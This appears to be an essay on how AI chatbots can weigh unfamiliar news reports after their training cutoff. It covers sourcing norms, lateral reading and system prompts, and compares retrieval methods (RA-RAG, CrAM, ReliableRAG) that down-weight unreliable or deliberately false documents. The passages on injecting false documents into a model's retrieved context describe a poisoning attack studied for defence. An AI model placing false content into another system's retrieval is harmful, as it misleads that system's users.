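A model could have found similar reasons to doubt a true report that November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). He had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI. Earlier models were trained on text in which the problem was open and many announced proofs had failed. The announcement also came from a company with much to gain, and few reporters could judge the mathematics. A model that considered only plausibility, motive and news coverage might well have denied the report.

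The primary record settles the matter. The public proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean community certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Anyone repeating the check must also confirm that the final statement is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof uses no unjustified assumptions. Neither the author's motive nor more news coverage affects whether the proof is correct.

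A chatbot usually can't run such a check while a user waits, so it must rely on others' reports. Those reports deserve a lot of trust because other experts can repeat the check and would gain attention by finding an error. In the first hours, a chatbot should have said that a public proof existed but the independent checks were not finished. After the certification, it should have said that the hypothesis was proved.

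Most primary records are less conclusive. A filing in a company register shows that someone told the registry about a new director, which is good evidence of the appointment but not proof. Still, both cases are a reason to look for a record before dismissing a story as too strange to be true.

### What journalists and Wikipedia editors do

Many newsrooms want two sources before they publish a sensitive claim. The Associated Press routinely requires more than one source when the sources are anonymous, but allows a single authoritative source who gives enough detail to leave no doubt. The equivalent for a model is two separate origins, but always requiring two would exclude many true minor events. The exception for an authoritative source helps here, since a county's own notice of a resignation can be enough.

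Wikipedia's guidance on reliable sources warns that breaking news often contains serious errors and advises editors to wait a day or two before adding details. A chatbot's user wants an answer now, so the chatbot can instead say that the report is only hours old and that early details often change.

Fact-checkers also use lateral reading, which means leaving an unfamiliar site to see what others say about it. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew, education researchers at Stanford, watched professional fact-checkers, historians and students evaluate websites. The fact-checkers quickly left the page and searched elsewhere, while the historians and students often stayed and were fooled by its official-looking name or logo. A site's description of itself can also mislead. Nota, the company behind the local news network that copied from 53 journalists, had told Axios that its editorial staff fact-checked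 and wrote every story, but one of its writers later admitted rewriting other outlets' stories with the company's AI tools.

Lateral reading works poorly when nobody has written about a site, and people can fake a reputation. Techdirt describes an apparently invented freelancer, Margaux Blanchard, whose stories appeared in at least six publications. Each article made the next one more credible, and a search for her name would have turned up respectable outlets. One of her pitches was about Gravemont, supposedly a former mining town in Colorado where people trained to investigate deaths. Joshi reports in *The fake journalist and AI writing our news* that the editor Jacob Furedi became suspicious of the pitch when he looked for more details. The town doesn't seem to exist. A model should therefore look up the places and events in a story as well as its author.

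### What AI companies tell their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to hold calibrated beliefs and to be suitably sceptical of unreliable websites. It leaves most of the method to the model's judgement.

Anthropic's system prompts are more specific but have covered only a few events. According to the programmer Simon Willison, Claude 4.6 would have denied that Donald Trump was president, so Anthropic stated in the prompt that he was. It dropped the sentence for Claude 4.7, whose training data ran to January 2026.

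The prompt for Claude Opus 5 describes a suspension related to export controls that happened after the model's cutoff. Anthropic tells the model that it knows of these events only from this notice, that it should confirm them if asked, and that things may have changed since. The model should check for newer information if it can search, and otherwise suggest Anthropic's site. This handles a post-cutoff event well because it gives the model a source, a warning that the information may be out of date, and a way to check. But Anthropic won't write a notice about every minor event, such as a county clerk's resignation, so the prompt would also need a general instruction that an unfamiliar event after the cutoff may be real.

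Anthropic hasn't published Claude's guidelines on search and citation, the instructions that matter most here. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the published prompt is used in some chats with web search turned off. When Willison asked Claude about its prompt, it answered that those guidelines come in separate blocks. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Claude's instructions mention copies or primary records.

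OpenAI's counterpart to the constitution is its Model Spec, which OpenAI describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as its formal framework for model behaviour. The blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, which summarises an earlier release, lists "Express uncertainty" as a guideline, the type of rule that context overrides most easily, and "Do not lie" as a higher-ranking rule.

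Early versions of the Spec also ranked possible outcomes. A confident right answer was best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking works reasonably well for settled facts but less well for uncertain news. A model that says "probably not" whenever a claim has a 24% chance of being true will be wrong about a quarter of the time, even though its confidence is correct. The ranking places each of those wrong answers below no answer, which could lead a model to withhold useful estimates.

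### Weighting pages by reliability

Part of the procedure could run in software before the model answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes RA-RAG, a system in which a model answers a question once for each source, using only that source's documents. The system discards answers that the documents don't support, groups the rest by meaning, and takes a weighted vote.

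The system estimates the weights without human fact-checkers. It starts by giving every source an equal vote on a set of test questions, then measures how often each source agreed with the winning answer:

$$\hat{w}_i = \frac{\text{answers from source } i \text{ that match the winner}}{\text{answers from source } i}, \qquad v_i = N\hat{w}_i - 1$$

Here $N$ is the number of sources and $v_i$ is the source's new weight. If there are $N$ possible answers, a source that picks at random agrees with the winning answer $1/N$ of the time and gets a weight of zero. The system repeats the vote with the new weights until they stop changing.

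In one example, the question was when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* would return. Two sources gave November 2018, and a third correctly gave November 2017. A simple majority vote picked 2018. RA-RAG picked 2017 because it had estimated the third source's reliability at 0.89 and the other two at 0.26 and 0.32.

Hwang and colleagues also tested the method on real claims, using Google News to check them. It judged 95% and 93% of the claims correctly for two politicians, but only 79.5% of the posts from an X account that posted breaking news. The researchers attribute the lower score to a shortage of corroborating sources for recent events. That score is not much better than the 74% the method would have got by calling every post true, since 180 of the 244 posts were true.

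The vote doesn't help when only one source has an answer, because that answer wins whatever its weight. A developer would have to show the user the source's estimated reliability as a confidence level, or have the model abstain when that estimate is below a set minimum. The vote can also mislead when sites copy one another's false stories, because agreement counts as a sign of accuracy in the first vote.

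Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CrAM*, intervene inside the model instead. A language model has many components called attention heads, which determine how much each earlier word influences the next one. CrAM reduces the influence of words from documents with low credibility scores. It first rescales the scores so that they run from 0 to 1:

$$\bar{s}_i = \frac{s_i - \min(S)}{\max(S) - \min(S)}$$

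Here $s_i$ is a document's score and $S$ is the set of all the scores. CrAM multiplies the attention on each document's words by $\bar{s}_i$, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. It does this only in the attention heads that most affect wrong answers. To find them, the researchers took about 100 questions with a false document and measured how much the wrong answer's probability fell when they blocked each head's attention to that document.

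With four Wikipedia passages, Llama 3 8B answered 33.1% of one set of questions correctly. Adding a false document cut this to 16.0%. CrAM raised it to 36.9% with perfect credibility scores and to 30.7% with scores from GPT-3.5. Deleting low-scoring documents gave 26.6%. Accuracy with perfect scores may have exceeded 33.1% because some false documents mentioned the right answer to deny it.

The formula compares documents only with one another. The lowest-scoring document gets a weight of 0 even if it is nearly as credible as the rest. If there is only one document, or all the scores are equal, the formula divides zero by zero. CrAM can therefore help a model prefer a newspaper to a content farm, but not decide how far to believe a content farm that is its only source.

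A 2026 successor, *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues), scores individual statements because one article can contain both true and false ones. It breaks documents into short statements, each made up of parts such as a person, a relationship and a place. A language model scores each statement's credibility from 0 to 10, and the system combines this score with the statement's relevance to the question. It then links the best statements into a chain of reasoning. The table shows the percentage of HotpotQA questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly after the researchers added one false document per question. Without that document, the model answered 49.9% correctly.

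| Method | With perfect scores | With scores from a model |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 19.3% | 19.3% |
| Telling the model the scores | 48.4% | 38.5% |
| Deleting low-scoring documents | Not tested | 38.6% |
| CrAM | 50.8% | 33.4% |
| ReliableRAG (one of two versions) | 53.4% | 40.3% |

With realistic scores, all the methods did much worse, and ReliableRAG did only slightly better than deleting documents. Getting good scores is therefore a bigger problem than using them.

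This is harder for news. ReliableRAG's scorer rates a statement on whether the people and things in it are real and established, and whether the relationship between them is genuine. A model can judge that only from what it learned in training, so it may give a low score to a true report about a new company or a newly appointed official. Hwang and colleagues make a similar objection to CrAM, since the purpose of retrieval is to supply information the model lacks.

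Scoring by type of source avoids this problem but is crude. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) multiplied each document's relevance by a fixed reliability for its type of source. On 120 health documents, this raised the share of good documents among the top five results from 0.48 to 0.72. The method relied on labels that identified the poor sources, and a fake local newspaper wouldn't carry such a label.

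*ConflictRAG* (2026) detects contradictions between documents and distinguishes factual conflicts from those that arise because the documents have different dates. That would help when an old page lists one county clerk and a new page lists another, since both could have been correct when published. When every page repeats the same story, there is no contradiction to detect.

### Background checks on outlets

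A short description of an outlet can give reasons that a score leaves out. In *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning*, Schlichtkrull (2024) proposes giving models such descriptions, including each outlet's owner, funding, political leaning and failed fact-checks. He collected 6,709 of them from Media Bias/Fact Check and tested whether models could write their own.

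GPT-3.5 reproduced only 22.7% of the facts in the human-written descriptions from memory and 26.1% with Google search, while contradicting about 6%. Schlichtkrull also showed 11 researchers pairs of GPT-4 answers to controversial questions, one written with such an incomplete description as a background check and one without. The researchers still preferred the answer with the check 165 times and the other 26 times, with 29 ties. They also rated the answers with checks as less misleading, at 1.57 on a five-point scale compared with 2.58. The participants all worked on related subjects and judged only 20 pairs each, so the study shows that such answers appeal to experts but doesn't show that the answers are better calibrated.

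*MEDIAREF* (Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum, 2026) provides 21,921 documents about 200 outlets so that researchers can repeat these tests without paying for searches. Newer models did little better. GPT-5 mini recovered 24.8% of the facts from memory and 27.8% with the documents, and its error rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%.

The results were worst for local news. The researchers rated how much a description helped a reader judge the outlet, from 0 to 3. Among 34 local outlets, 71% scored 1 or less. One model wrote that there was no public record of The Jackson Sun failing a fact-check. That could be true of an excellent paper or one that no fact-checker has examined. A model should treat this lack of information as a reason for uncertainty and not count it for or against the paper.

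A background check relies on sources that may need checking too. Schlichtkrull accepts that this could go on forever and that users must start by trusting something. In practice, a model can stop when another check is unlikely to change its answer.

### Three answers to one question

Suppose a user asks whether Dana Whitlock, the clerk of Marlow County, has resigned. (The person and the county are invented.) It is 5 December, well after the model's cutoff. A search finds a 3 December article on a little-known site, which says that Whitlock resigned on 1 December because money was missing. It also finds three rewrites of that article. The county's website lists Whitlock as clerk on a page last updated in October. No newspaper regularly covers the county.

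A credulous model might answer:

> Yes. Dana Whitlock resigned on 1 December after money went missing from the clerk's office, according to multiple news outlets.

This counts four pages as several outlets and presents an accusation as a fact. A dismissive model might answer:

> No. Dana Whitlock is still the Marlow County clerk. Reports of a resignation are fabricated and come from AI-generated websites.

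This treats an old staff page as current, and it assumes that an event is invented because a machine may have written the article. A better answer would be:

> I can't confirm it. An article from 3 December on a little-known site says Whitlock resigned on 1 December, and the other three pages I found repeat it. The county's website still lists Whitlock, but that page dates from October. I'd roughly guess there's a 40% to 70% chance that the resignation is real. The clerk's office could tell you, and the county board's minutes should eventually record it. I last checked on 5 December.

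The range is wide because nobody has measured how often sites like this are right about resignations. The answer is also longer than many people would like, so for a casual question the model could just say that it found one little-known site reporting the resignation and no official confirmation.

### Silence or attribution

The better answer attributes the resignation to its source and leaves out the missing money. Some people would leave out the resignation too, while others would attribute both claims.

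Ahdritz and Kleiman expect a model to abstain when its only source is fictional or completely unattributed. Under Wikipedia's policy on living people, editors should leave out an allegation against a public figure unless several reliable, independent sources report it. Attributing an accusation to its source gives the accused person limited protection, because readers may remember the accusation and forget where it came from. In English defamation law, repeating someone else's false accusation can be as serious as making it. If the answer ends up on the web, later models may also learn the claim despite any warning attached to it, as Mayne and colleagues found with their labelled documents.

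False stories can harm organisations too. BirminghamWatch says the company in the Alabama story doesn't exist, but the blogger's correction calls the article "the piece about 1819 News", the name of a real Alabama news site. An answer beginning "According to The Editorial" could still have made a user think that this site had destroyed 47 newspapers.

The case for attribution is strongest when the user has already heard the claim. Refusing to discuss it leaves them with the original page and no warning about it. Schlichtkrull notes that the International Fact-Checking Network requires its members to disclose a source's relevant interests when these could affect its accuracy, and he argues that models should follow experts' practice. Silence can also help people who want accurate reports hidden. For example, the fake staff pages of the South Florida Standard may have been there to bury such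 reports about people with fraud convictions. If a single weak report says that a town's water is contaminated, a resident would probably want to hear about it before anyone confirms it.

A model should base its confidence on the evidence, but it should also weigh the likely harm when deciding what to mention without being asked. If a user asks who the county clerk is, the model can mention the reported resignation, because that affects the answer. It shouldn't volunteer an accusation of theft that rests on one little-known site. If the user asks directly about the missing money, the model should say that the accusation comes from one little-known site, whether the site cites any evidence, and what a search for charges or an audit found. It should also check that any record it finds concerns the same Dana Whitlock. Some true accusations will therefore go unmentioned until someone asks or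 better evidence appears. For a private person or minor official, that delay usually does less harm than spreading a false accusation.
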